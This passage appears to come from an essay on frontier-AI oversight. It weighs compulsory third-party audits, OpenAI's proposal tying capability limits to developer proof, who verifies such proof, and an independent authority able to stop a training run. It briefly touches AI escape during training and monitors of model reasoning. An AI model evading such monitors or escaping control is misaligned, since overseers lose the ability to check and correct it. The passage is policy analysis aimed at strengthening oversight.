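A statute can make an outside audit compulsory, and Illinois SB 315 takes this approach. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on 30 November for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Under a legal duty, an audit no longer depends on the developer's invitation, because the developer cannot decline to be examined.

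Making audits compulsory does not ensure that auditors are good, and a poor audit may be worse than none if people trust it. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry group, found few organisations able to do rigorous assessments and no technical standards to make their methods consistent. Auditors who lack the skills or standards for a rigorous assessment will tend to check what is easy to check, such as whether a document exists and has the right signatures. The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser. A yearly audit would also miss most of the changes in the table above, unless the auditor could see live measurements between audits.

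OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, would put the burden of proof on developers before they cross each agreed limit on capability. The timing is the plan's best feature, because an audit after a training run cannot prevent an escape during it. Pachocki also wants developers to agree, by the time a new model is first used, on how to red-team the kinds of safety case the others use, which would bring in people with the skill to find real defeaters.

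OpenAI has not said who would decide that the proof is good enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from tests on the company's internal code. Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki's essay suggested a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning as one possible milestone. Reuters found that the essay did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*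 (2026) reports. Until someone settles these questions, a developer could set the limit, measure its own model and accept its own argument.

British nuclear inspectors avoid most of these objections because they have technical staff, access and the power to refuse permission. No organization has all three for frontier AI. In the meantime, the developer of the cluster could divide the work. Its own reviewers would check each change on the day it happens. An outside team, on a contract that the developer cannot end early, would search for defeaters and publish how many it found and how many remain unanswered. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on finishing the run would have the power to stop it.
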